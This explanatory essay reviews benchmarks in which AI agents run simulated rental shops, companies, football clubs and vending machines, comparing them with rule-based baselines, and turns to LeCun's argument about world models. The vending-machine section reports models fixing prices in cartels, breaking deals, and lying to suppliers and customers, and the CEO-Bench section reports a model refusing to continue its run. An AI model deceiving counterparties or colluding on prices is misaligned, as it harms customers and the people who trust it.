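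The shop starts with 27 items and 3,000 yuan in cash, and it can buy from a catalogue of 46 products. About 1,100 booking requests arrive during the season, up to two weeks ahead, and walk-in customers compete for the same tents and chairs. Returned equipment must be cleaned and can be rented again the next day at the earliest. The software confirms bookings without checking that the equipment will be available. If the shop fails to honour a booking, it pays the customer compensation, which rises from 25% of the first day's rent with a week's notice to 100% on the day itself.

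The shop can hold equipment with a total purchase cost of at most 2,142 yuan, however much cash it earns. Once it reaches that limit, it has to sell something before it can buy anything else, and a sale frees capital only the next day. Keeping a rarely rented lantern therefore has an opportunity cost.

The score is the shop's final cash plus the resale value of its equipment, minus its debts. Huang and colleagues ran seven models once in each of two worlds, which have the same weather but different random seeds for chance events such as potential customers arriving. They also ran a fixed set of rules called Calendar. The table shows the value created, which is the score minus the shop's starting value of 3,397 yuan. The last column shows the share of pending booking-days with a projected shortage, which the next part explains.

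| Agent | Value, first world | Value, second world | Average value | Bookings delivered | Booking-days short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 2,460 | 2,653 | 2,557 | 254 | 6% |
| Calendar (fixed rule) | 1,104 | 1,135 | 1,120 | 157 | – |
| GPT 6 Luna | 1,237 | 658 | 947 | 207 | 9% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 1,198 | 274 | 736 | 263 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 610 | 662 | 636 | 297 | 7% |
| Kimi K3 | 403 | −94 | 155 | 239 | 22% |
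| GLM 5.2 | 120 | −582 | −231 | 244 | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −645 | −502 | −573 | 295 | 34% |

Sol's first place looks solid, even though each model ran only once in each of the two worlds. It beat the next best model by 1,223 yuan in the first world and 1,991 in the second, while no model's result differed by more than 924 yuan between the worlds. The order in the middle of the table is much less certain. Luna beat Opus by 627 yuan in the first world and trailed it by 5 in the second. Without repeated runs, we can't separate the effect of the world from chance variation in a model's choices.

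Calendar accepts any booking whose rent exceeds the cleaning cost if enough equipment is free on those days. It never holds out for a better offer, yet it beat Opus, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek in both worlds. It took in less rent than any of the four, but its lower costs more than made up the difference.

Calendar's prices may explain part of its success. Huang and colleagues chose its twelve products, their prices and the stock targets by hand and used the same settings in both worlds, but they don't explain how they chose them. If they adjusted the prices after trial runs in the simulator, those prices reflected knowledge of the customers that the models had to acquire during the season. Calendar's 1,120 yuan is a fair measure of what a steady routine with sensible prices can earn, but it is weaker evidence that a simple program would beat these models in an unfamiliar shop. Running a newly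 written rule in new worlds would test that better.

### Bookings the stock could not support

After each day's trade, the researchers checked whether the shop could expect to have enough equipment ready in time for every accepted booking. Each booking counts once for every day it is pending. Sol, Opus and Luna had a projected shortage on 6% to 9% of these booking-days, and the other four models on 21% to 34%. A projected shortage does not always lead to failure, because the shop can still buy equipment or change the booking. But the three more careful models also delivered 91% to 96% of their bookings, excluding ordinary customer cancellations, while the other four delivered 73% to 85%.

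Much of the difference came from the day needed for cleaning. The researchers checked newly accepted bookings twice, first as if equipment could go out again on the day it came back, and then with one day for cleaning. For DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and MiMo, the share of bookings the stock could cover was 5 to 22 percentage points lower in the second check. For the other three models, it was at most 4 points lower.

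DeepSeek applied the cleaning rule inconsistently. In one season it had applied the rule correctly by day 39, but on days 144 and 145 it planned to send sleeping pads out again on the day they came back. On day 178, it counted one usable chair for a booking that needed three. But it had already confirmed the pickup for the day the other chairs were due back, and it inferred from its own confirmation that same-day reuse was allowed. It wrote this conclusion in its notes for the next day. The chairs came back on time but were still being cleaned at pickup, and the shop paid 16 yuan in compensation.

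Sol made a simpler mistake and double-booked its only long-running lantern. It promised the lantern to one customer for days 90 to 92, and four days later promised it to another for days 89 to 92, even though it had looked up the first booking before accepting the second. The second customer collected the lantern first, and cancelling the first booking cost 40.50 yuan.

The agents lacked a check that ran every time; neither mistake came from a bad forecast or a lost count. The shop's software kept exact stock records, like the ledgers in the game systems described earlier, and the agents could read them. A few lines of code comparing dates and quantities would have caught the lantern mistake. Calendar runs such a check before every booking. The models had a fixed set of business tools and could not write and run their own scripts, so these results may understate what the same models could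 do in a better harness.

### Prices that were too low

Opus kept a reliable schedule and delivered more bookings than any other model, but it created only a quarter as much value as Sol. Huang and colleagues found 77 customer requests that both models had completed with the same equipment on the same dates, and Opus charged less for 75 of them. Its total rent on these bookings was 30% lower than Sol's in one world and 37% lower in the other. After customers rejected a quote, Opus repeatedly wrote notes recommending lower prices.

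The matched bookings probably exaggerate what Opus could have gained by charging more, because they include only requests where the customer accepted Sol's higher price and leave out any customers it drove away. Across all bookings, Sol's higher prices still earned it more. It made about 6,930 yuan a season from reservations, compared with about 6,130 for Opus, although Opus delivered 43 more bookings on average.

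The rent lost on the 77 pairs is about 320 yuan per world, or a sixth of the gap in value between the two models. This figure leaves out the rent lost when cheap bookings occupy equipment that other customers want. In two of the pairs, the customer rented a table, two chairs and cookware for four days. Sol charged 60 yuan for each of these bookings and Opus charged 33. Opus later set aside other offers because the cookware was already taken.

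Luna made the opposite error and held equipment back for too long. It promised a sleeping pad for a pickup twelve days away and refused to rent it to walk-in customers in the meantime. Using the next day's records, the researchers found a rental that would have ended a week before the pickup and earned 9.76 yuan after cleaning and wear. They checked 40 days in each run for similar missed rentals and found at least one on 31% of days for Luna, compared with 12.5% for Sol. Each test changed a single day and did not follow the consequences, so the gains cannot be added up to estimate the profit lost over the season.

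Agents also sometimes left money tied up in the wrong equipment. On day 49 of one season, Luna considered buying comfortable chairs at 36 yuan each instead of the 103-yuan model it owned, and worked out which table it could sell to pay for them, but it didn't buy the cheaper chairs until day 116. In the same world, after customers had turned down quotes for lightweight chairs, Sol sold an unused one and bought a comfortable chair the next day. Sol earned 1.38 yuan a day for every 100 yuan it had invested in equipment, while Opus and Luna each earned just under one yuan.

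The models could compare two uses of a resource when they could see both. When two of DeepSeek's bookings needed the same sleeping bag and pad, it paid 7.86 yuan to cancel the one worth 13.20 and kept the one worth 73.50. But most of the opportunity cost of an ordinary booking comes from customers who have not yet asked for anything, so an agent can only estimate it from past demand.

### Combining a language model with a stock formula

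Shops that sell goods face a similar problem when they decide how much to order. Let p be the profit on each unit sold and h the cost of keeping an unsold unit for one period. An extra unit earns p if a customer wants it and costs h if nobody does. It is worth ordering as long as the chance that somebody wants it is above h/(p + h). The shop should therefore stock enough to meet all demand in a fraction

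ρ = p/(p + h)

of periods. If a sale earns 4 yuan and an unsold unit costs 1, that fraction is 80%.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of applying this reasoning on 1,320 simulated ordering problems. The first is a standard formula that estimates the average and spread of past demand, uses ρ to set a stock target, and orders enough to reach it. The second is a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. The last two combine the model and the formula. In one, the model receives the formula's recommendation and makes the final decision. In the other, the model forecasts demand and delivery times, and the formula turns the forecast into an order.

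The score is the profit as a share of what the shop would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over, with losses counted as zero. The second and third columns cover only problems with reliable delivery. In the last column, each order has a one-in-four chance of never arriving and otherwise takes one to three periods.

| Who decides | All problems | Invented demand | Real clothing sales | Late or lost orders |
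|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Formula recommends, model decides | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |
| Model forecasts, formula decides | 0.501 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.218 |

When delivery is reliable, it works best to have the model forecast demand and the formula set the order. The model can use the fact that swimwear sells in summer, and it can detect when demand starts to rise or fall. When demand fluctuated around a constant average, the formula alone did best, scoring 0.802 compared with 0.653 for the model alone, partly because the model sometimes treated random variation as a trend. When orders could disappear, the model had to make the final decision, because the formula assumes that every order arrives on time.

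The formula was a weak baseline in some respects. It gives all past demand equal weight, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist could add statistical methods for detecting shifts in demand. The main results also come from a small, fast model, so a stronger model might need the formula less.

The most telling result is that the model alone ordered nearly the same amounts whatever the costs. As ρ rises from 0.50 to 0.95, running out becomes much more expensive relative to overstocking, so a shop should hold more stock. The share of periods that ended with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% with the formula, but only from 74% to 76% with the model alone. Like Opus with its discounts, the model gave too little weight to what its choices cost, even though here the prompt stated the costs and no customer's behaviour was in doubt.

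People improved the results when they made the final decisions. In an experiment with 69 participants and three of the problems, people who saw the recommendations of both the formula and the model averaged 0.534. The same combination scored 0.482 without a person. When people could only give the model general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464.

### Tokens and tool calls as a budget

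An agent also uses resources of its own. The OutfitterBench score excludes the cost of running the models, although DeepSeek read more than 440 million tokens of text in each season. Agents in ordinary use often have a limit on tokens, steps or tool calls, so they must decide which searches and checks are worth making.

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026), Lamb, Golinski and colleagues trained two small models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to work within a stated budget. The tasks came mainly from AppWorld, where the agent controls everyday apps by writing Python code. At every turn, the agent received its total and remaining budget in words. Before training, this information was not enough for either model to finish most tasks in time. With a budget of 36 steps, the smaller model finished only 19% and the larger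 one 37%.

The researchers compared eleven training rewards. The simplest one that takes the budget into account gives 1 for a success within the budget and 0 for anything else. On average, it trailed the best reward at each budget by 3.3 percentage points, while the best of the more elaborate rewards trailed by 2.9. Stopping every practice run at the limit widened the gap to 7.6 points, apparently because the agent then learned nothing from runs that went over. Agents kept to the budget most closely when any overspending earned a reward of −1, but they finished fewer tasks, and the gap was 6 points. Under that reward, failing within the budget scores higher than succeeding just outside it, so an agent near its limit has reason to give up.

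Besides stopping early, the 9-billion-parameter agents made more calls to the apps in each step when they had fewer steps. They made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of ten steps and about 1.5 with a budget of 32. An agent trained only to complete tasks made about one call per step at either budget.

The better agents kept their advantage at budgets between and beyond the six used in training. Those trained with step budgets also kept it on harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks, without retraining. But agents act through Python in the same way on ASTRA, so it differs less from AppWorld than it might appear. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each type of resource, so their results don't show whether an agent that has learned to save steps will also save tokens, or whether it can trade one for the other.

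Two related studies found similar benefits. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with budgets of one to five searches. Its accuracy on one set of questions rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight, a larger budget than any in training. In *ContextBudget*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treated the space in a model's input as the scarce resource. Their agent is given the length of the next document before reading it and decides which earlier material to condense to make room. They trained it on two questions at a time and tested it on up to 32. With 16 questions, a trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.0 out of 16. The best alternative scored 2.5, and the same method without training scored 1.2.

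These budgets are easier to manage than a rental shop's. The program subtracts exactly what the agent uses, and nothing the agent promises today reserves any of next week's tokens. Each task also has its own budget, so an agent never has to decide which of two tasks should get the last thousand tokens. Sun and colleagues reward unused searches, but the reward doesn't depend on what those searches could achieve elsewhere.

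To divide one budget among several tasks, an agent would need to know how much each task will take and how likely it is to succeed. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could estimate this in four settings, including software repair and a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded complete runs, replayed each one up to a given step, and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

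In all 20 combinations of model and setting, underestimates were more common than overestimates, whereas the agents in *AgentTime* tended to overestimate how long their tasks would take. On runs that ended in failure, the models still considered success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Although they declared success impossible late, stopping at the first such declaration would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while reducing the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In the warehouse, which has separate limits on money, time and storage space, the models' ranges contained the true figure only 17% to 50% of the time.

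Training improved the estimates of smaller models, but a model trained to estimate its needs in one setting kept only 17% to 36% of its score in another. Knowing how many tokens a box-pushing puzzle takes doesn't help an agent estimate how many a web search will take. The habits that Lamb and colleagues taught transferred much better, perhaps because combining several calls in one step saves steps in almost any task.

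## Running a simulated company for hundreds of days

The head of a company has to decide how much to spend on advertising, product development and research, all of which use up cash weeks before they bring any in. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave language model agents this job for 500 simulated days. Three models made money in their best runs, but none made as much as a simple program with fixed rules. The agents may lack a good model of how the business works, but several other causes could produce the same result.

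### A software company with hidden customers

The company sells software subscriptions. It starts with $1 million and no customers. If its cash falls below zero, it goes bankrupt and the run ends. The score is the cash left on day 500. In each simulated week, the agent can search a database of 19 tables, run its own Python scripts and use 34 tools, for example to set prices, buy advertising or negotiate with business customers. It can take any number of turns before moving on to the next week.

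The bookkeeping is simple:

cash tomorrow = cash today + subscription payments + income from in-product ads − costs

The payments are hard to predict. The simulator has 26 groups of customers, and each customer subscribes only if the product's quality exceeds their minimum, which rises with the price. The agent can't see these minimums or how satisfied its customers are, so it has to infer both from payments, cancellations, support tickets and simulated social media posts. It also has to work out which of five advertising channels attracts each group best.

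Delays make the inference harder. Customers pay once every 30 days and decide then whether to stay, so a bad price takes a month to have its full effect. Research projects finish at uncertain times. A competitor also keeps raising the quality that customers expect, and it matches general improvements faster than improvements aimed at one group. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

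### Best runs and bankruptcies

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, always with the same random seed. The table gives their mid-2026 results for eight of the models and for the rule-based baseline.

| Agent | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | $15,756,000 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,000 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,314,000 | 2 of 3 |
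| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,000 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |

Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy, so a model's best run overstates its typical performance. Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. If a bankrupt run counts as zero, Sol's average is $3.8 million, a third of its best result. Opus 4.8 went bankrupt once, on day 134, so its average can't be higher than $1.6 million. The three models that never went bankrupt lost more than 60% of their starting cash in every run.

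Fable's third run stopped around day 385, and Chen and colleagues count it as a bankruptcy. But they note on their project page (June 2026) that one Fable run stopped because the model refused to continue, and that in the other two, some requests went to Opus 4.8 after refusals. If these notes describe the same runs, the third run did not fail for business reasons, and the $12.6 million was partly the work of another model.

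The three profitable models also made their money in different ways. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early, then stopped investing and had no customers left by the middle of the run. Sol did much the same and had none by day 420. Fable kept a smaller group of customers until the final week. Because only the final cash counts, it makes sense to stop investing at some point, but Sol spent its last 80 days without subscription income.

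### Where the baseline's $15.8 million came from

The rule-based baseline never changes its prices. It spends a fixed amount each day on development and advertising for one or two chosen customer groups, adjusts server capacity to match recent use, and cuts optional spending when cash runs low. It does no market research and never negotiates.

Chen and colleagues ran 24 versions of this program, each for the full 500 days on the same seed that the agents faced, and reported the best. The agents had no such practice, since each of their runs began without any memory of the others. The program also chose where to advertise using the simulator's table of the best channel for each group, which was hidden from the agents.

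The program also had useful knowledge built into its design. Improvements aimed at one group are harder for the competitor to copy, and all 24 versions spent at least 91% of their development money on them. The agents had to discover the value of such improvements themselves. Fable spent 88% of its development money on them, Opus 4.8 spent 51%, and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three runs, spent 11%.

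A simple policy can therefore earn $15.8 million if its designers know the simulator. This is weak evidence that fixed rules would beat these agents in an unfamiliar company. Chen and colleagues give only the best result of the 24 versions, so a typical version may well have earned less than Fable. They also make a rough estimate that a company could earn up to about $2.2 billion. To get this figure, they assume the company wins and keeps every customer group, then cut the total by about half to allow for difficulties.

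The agents might not have gained much from practice anyway. In early experiments, Epoch AI had models play a long board game repeatedly, and their scores hardly improved and stayed well below those of an expert human. But that result may not carry over to running a company, and nobody seems to have given agents 24 practice runs on CEO-Bench.

### Rules and people in other simulations

Baselines built in other ways have done less well against agents. In *CEO ARENA*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) placed eight companies in one market for 500 days, each starting with $500,000. They found their rule-based manager through a separate search over 75 simulated worlds. In results from September 2026, it lost $47,000 on average, while GPT-6 Astra gained $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. The other five models did worse than the rule-based manager. However, the team had tuned it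 for markets with nine companies, so it may not have been the best rule for eight.

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) make a harder comparison, using some of the newest models, in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*. In their SMB Bench, an agent buys fresh produce for a wholesaler for 90 days. The baseline is an ordinary buying rule based on the past 14 days of sales, current stock and suppliers' quotes. In November 2026, only three of 16 models averaged more than its $6,412. Claude Fable 5.2 made about $7,300, while Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra each made a little over $7,700. A longer script based on wholesalers' actual practices earned $10,795. It used only information the agents could also see, so hidden knowledge of the simulator can't explain its lead.

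A hand-written script did far worse than AI models at running a football club. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had agents manage a club for 20 seasons. In August 2026, the script averaged 17 points, while the 15 models scored between 37 and 91. Claude Fable 5 came first, close to the 95.5 points of a program that could read the players' hidden abilities and the sellers' hidden prices. The gap looks small partly because the scale is logarithmic. If the whole gap came from titles and high league finishes, the program would have earned nearly 30% more points for them than Claude Fable 5 did.

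FM-Bench also tested six people who had never played it before, giving each one attempt. Four lost their jobs for good, and the other two scored 60 and 75. The higher score matched Gemini 3.5 Flash's and was 16 points below Fable's. Because all six were beginners, the results are weak evidence of how experienced players would do. Chen and colleagues report no human runs for CEO-Bench, so its rule-based program is the only concrete baseline for comparison.

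### What is scarce, delayed and hidden

Scores from these simulations are hard to compare because the simulations limit different things. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) limits how many actions the manager can take. In its simulation, EnterpriseArena, an agent runs a lending company's finances for 132 months. Each month it can close the books, which reveals the company's true position, or ask investors for money, but not both. A successful request brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested after one to six months, with every delay equally likely. A company with enough cash for three months therefore has only a 50% chance of getting the money in time, even if investors agree. In March 2026, across eleven models, only 16% of runs lasted all 132 months, and a model with 9 billion parameters did much better than a related one with 397 billion.

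YC-Bench (April 2026) is closer to CEO-Bench. According to SuanNi's *How Top AI Models Survived a Year‑Long Virtual Startup Simulation*, the agent runs a startup with eight employees and $200,000 for one simulated year and sees only part of the company's state. AI-Radar's *YC-Bench* reports that, over three runs, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with $1.00 million. Many other models ended with less than they started with. Wang and colleagues report that the best predictor of success was how much a model used its scratchpad for notes, which suggests memory mattered a good deal.

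*FromPitch2Board* (Zang, 2026) also uses football management, but varies how much of the job the agent has to do. The table compares the seven simulations.

| Simulation | What is scarce | What is delayed | What is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | Cash | Monthly payments and cancellations; research results | Customers' satisfaction, budgets and quality standards |
| CEO Arena | Cash, stock, capacity and customers shared with rivals | Deliveries by 5–10 days; new capacity by 3–7 weeks; large research projects by months | Rivals' accounts and future shocks |
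| EnterpriseArena | Cash and one major action a month | New funding by 1–6 months | The company's true position until it closes the books |
| YC-Bench | Cash and eight employees | Feedback on decisions | Part of the company's state |
| SMB Bench | Cash and credit | Smaller orders from customers, weeks after a failed delivery | Sales lost while shelves are empty |
| FM-Bench | Money for transfers and wages | Returns on young players and facilities, by years | Players' abilities and sellers' lowest prices |
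| FromPitch2Board | Transfer and wage budgets | Ageing players and expiring contracts, over seasons | The abilities of other clubs' players |

In SMB Bench, the agent's own decisions affect what it can observe. If the shop runs out of broccoli, its records show low sales, and a buyer who mistakes this for low demand will order even less. *CEO Arena* adds rivals who react, so an agent's forecast has to include their decisions too. In *KiranaBench* (2026), four agents run a neighbourhood shop as manager, cashier, helper and bookkeeper, so one agent's report can mislead another.

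### What the cash forecasts show

A company can fail because its agent predicted badly, but also because the agent misjudged the value of its cash, chose badly despite good predictions or stopped acting. Chen and colleagues tried to measure prediction separately by requiring the agent each week to forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead. During the first four weeks, Fable and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, three models that went bankrupt in every run.

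Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that the stronger models understood the business better. The result is consistent with that, but the comparison covers only five models, and the stronger ones may be better at many things besides forecasting. The early timing also makes the forecasts easier, because in its first weeks the company has few customers and its cash depends mostly on what the agent decides to spend. An agent can forecast that accurately just by keeping to its plan.

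Late forecasts can also be easy because little is left to change. On day 469 of its best run, Fable wrote a program that tracked when each group of customers would pay and how many might leave. Its central forecast was that the company would finish with $12.60 million, and the actual figure was $12.63 million. But the company already had $12.59 million, so assuming no change would have been almost as accurate.

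A cash forecast also covers only the strategy the agent follows, but choosing between two strategies requires a prediction for each. Two of the text world models described earlier forecast this same company fairly accurately but could not distinguish the results of different policies.

Chen and colleagues ran a 50-day version of CEO-Bench to test how much of the difficulty comes from the long horizon. Every tested model ended with less cash than it started with, and the researchers conclude that most models are weak even at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. This conclusion seems too strong. The company starts with no customers and has running costs, so even an agent that did nothing would end below its starting $1 million. In Fable's best 500-day run, cash had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30, before its investments paid off, and the rule-based program doesn't start advertising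 until day 20. Without a 50-day result for that program, we can't tell whether any policy could make a profit so quickly.

### Agents that ignore their own predictions

SMB Bench gives better evidence, because Bansal and colleagues compared what the agents wrote with what they then did. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a numerical forecast of demand for a product, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra, for example, recorded that broccoli had been sold out for seven days in a row but kept ordering too little, and was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

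Ordering less than the forecast can be sensible when unsold goods spoil. To test whether it was sensible here, Bansal and colleagues examined 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written, after a shortage, that it should order more. The models increased their orders in only eight. When the team replayed these episodes with the orders the models had noted, the company gained between 1.3% and 2.7% of its sales. In these cases, the models' predictions were good enough to earn the company more money if the models had acted on them.

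The agents were slower to understand delayed effects. In at least half of the simulated businesses' conditions, restaurants and caterers cut their future orders after an incomplete delivery. The nine models studied in detail went through 323 quarters in which this happened. The agent wrote that its own failed deliveries had caused the fall in orders in 21% of those quarters, and it both wrote this and protected all its customers from further shortages within three days in only 4% of the 323. Most of these failures therefore seem to be failures to find the cause, though the agents may have worked out more than they wrote down.

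Training can change what an agent does without much changing what it notices. Bansal and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by letting it continue from saved days in other agents' runs and rewarding it when it finished with more profit than those agents had. In a new business, it recognized the effects of empty shelves in 86% of cases, compared with 85% before training. But it withdrew protection from its customers once per quarter, down from about six times. Its average profit rose by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the gain could be due to chance.

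Models managing football clubs showed the same gap between notes and actions. In FM-Bench's shared league, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players, and in year 19 that it should buy young ones. It still finished with about 2.1 billion credits unused. The models did, however, fail to learn how to bid well. They needed a median of 30 offers to complete one signing, while the program that could see the sellers' hidden prices needed one. Bidding is hard to learn in this market because each rejected offer raises the price.

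Zang's experiment shows most clearly that a poor result need not come from a poor world model. GPT-5.6 first managed only the team, then could also buy players, and finally took on sales and budgets as well. Its average points per season were 46.1 in the first stage, 58.1 in the second and 46.8 in the third. The players, opponents and matches worked the same way throughout, so nothing suggests that GPT-5.6 had become worse at predicting them. It had mostly stopped acting, skipping 57.9% of its decisions in the third stage, up from 1.1% in the second. The scores of three other models showed no such drop relative to a simple reference policy.

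A good result doesn't prove much about the world model either. A policy can earn money through behavior that suits one simulator, as the rule-based program does without predicting anything. The theorem about capable agents applies only to those that succeed at a wide range of goals. A more direct test would be to have an agent predict the results of two decisions from the same day, then run both to check the predictions. SMB Bench makes this possible because it can already restart a company from any saved morning.

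### How much depends on the harness

The software around the model also affects the score. Chen and colleagues gave each agent a simple harness with a terminal and a memory file, and cleared the rest of its history at the start of every simulated week. When they instead ran Fable in Claude Code and Sol in Codex, both models took far fewer turns per day and earned less. The researchers suspect that these products' instructions, which are written for programming, caused the difference, but they could not see the instructions in full.

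In football, the same two products, Claude Code and Codex, helped. Zang used two DeepSeek models as full managers and compared these products and a third harness, Pi, with a simple harness that kept no memory between decisions. All three raised the average scores, by 0.18 to 0.48 standard deviations, although the smallest gain is within the margin of error. Switching between the two DeepSeek models in the same harness changed the score by less than 0.1. Chen's simple harness did keep memory, which may explain why the products helped in Zang's test but hurt in Chen's.

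A score on any of these benchmarks therefore reflects both the model and the harness. This also applies to the passive football manager, GPT-5.6, which Zang tested only in the harness without memory. A better harness might have kept it active.

### Vending machines with and without rivals

Vending-Bench 2 simulates a much smaller business. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives an agent $500 and has it run a vending machine for a simulated year. As Epoch AI explains, some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the final balance, averaged over five runs.

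Progress on this solo version has been uneven. Gemini 3 Pro, which led in late 2025, averaged $5,478. By about May 2026, the leaderboard in *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* listed GPT-5.4 at $6,144 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $7,204. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5, released in June, reached only about $5,700.

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, nearly nine times the best of these scores. Epoch AI presents this as what a strong human strategy could reach, but Andon Labs calculated it from earnings of $206 a day for 302 days, not from a person's play. The first version of Vending-Bench did include a human result, and Aigazine reports that Kimi K2 Thinking finished above it.

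Models rank very differently on Vending-Bench and CEO-Bench. Sonnet 4.6 beat Fable on Vending-Bench, but its best CEO-Bench run ended with $38,000, compared with Fable's $12.6 million. Opus 4.8 earned far more than Opus 4.7 on CEO-Bench, yet Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) found it much worse on Vending-Bench. A post on Backlist links this poor result to a weakness against adversarial agents, which the model's documentation also describes. Success on Vending-Bench depends partly on bargaining, whereas customers in CEO-Bench mostly follow fixed formulas and can't be persuaded. If both benchmarks mainly measured how well a model predicts a business, their rankings should agree more closely.

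In a competitive version, several agents run vending machines in the same area and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a summer 2026 test of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but this doesn't show progress over the earlier $7,204 because the location and the competition were different. dataqbs (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won an earlier contest with honest tactics, while Opus 4.7 deceived suppliers and customers.

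Money earned this way may not reflect better planning. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices, and it lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. In other Andon Labs simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs. An agent with ordinary demand forecasts can earn a lot if its rivals agree not to compete.

### Shops with real customers

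A few agents have also run real shops. In the best-known case, Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let employees talk it into discounts. In a second phase with newer models and better tools, Anthropic made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and loss-making weeks became much less common. Several things changed at once, so the new models may have helped as much as the checks.

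Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on the project, has since opened its own shops, including Andon Market, a physical store that dataqbs describes as fully managed by AI. Distill Intelligence reports that another of its agents, Mona, has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and knowingly lost money on an event to gain publicity. The sales figure isn't enough to tell whether the business is profitable, because that also depends on rent, wages and the cost of goods.

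In a simulation, a designer writes the rules that customers follow. Real shops avoid that weakness, but nobody can restart a real shop from the same morning with a different price. This makes it even harder to tell whether a loss came from a bad forecast, a bad decision or bad luck.

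## What these limits show about how close AI is to general intelligence

An agent that sells metal cubes for less than they cost doesn't seem close to matching a person. Sceptics build a general argument on failures of this kind. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and it has three steps:

1. A generally intelligent system must predict the consequences of its actions and use those predictions to plan.
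2. Current AI systems cannot do this over long periods and within real limits on money, energy or time.
3. Therefore current AI systems are not close to general intelligence.

"Close" to general intelligence can mean close in time as well as in ability. A system that fails today might succeed next year, so a sceptic who argues from current failures also needs a reason to expect them to last.

### LeCun's case against language models

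Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years, offers such a reason. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, when a machine may need thousands of trials to learn not to take a bend too fast. He suggested that people and animals have world models, which let them foresee a skid without experiencing it.

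The paper proposes a design for a machine that works the same way. One module generates sequences of actions, a world model predicts where they lead, and a cost module scores the results. The world model must also estimate whatever the sensors miss and predict at several time scales. The cost module has a fixed part, which measures present discomfort such as a low energy supply, and a trainable part, which predicts future discomfort. The trainable part is a value function, so the design includes most of what the delivery robot needs. But LeCun presented the design as a vision to work towards.

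LeCun later spoke more bluntly at a summit in India in February 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he said that agents cannot exist without predicting the consequences of actions and that language models cannot do this. He called language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence and added that no robot can yet do what a cat can do.

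LeCun concludes, partly from a comparison of data, that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. He estimates that all public internet text comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years. Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, gives LeCun's figure for the child's waking time as 16,000 hours, which works out to about 1.7 million bytes a second.

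The comparison is weaker than it looks. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Many current models also train on images and video, so a limit on text alone would not apply to them.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In July 2026, he was still arguing against language models in Paris, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). But the JEPA models he favours have limits too, such as being able to plan only over a short range. Tech Times also reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the JEPA training target with a proof but found current models brittle.

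### Where the critics disagree

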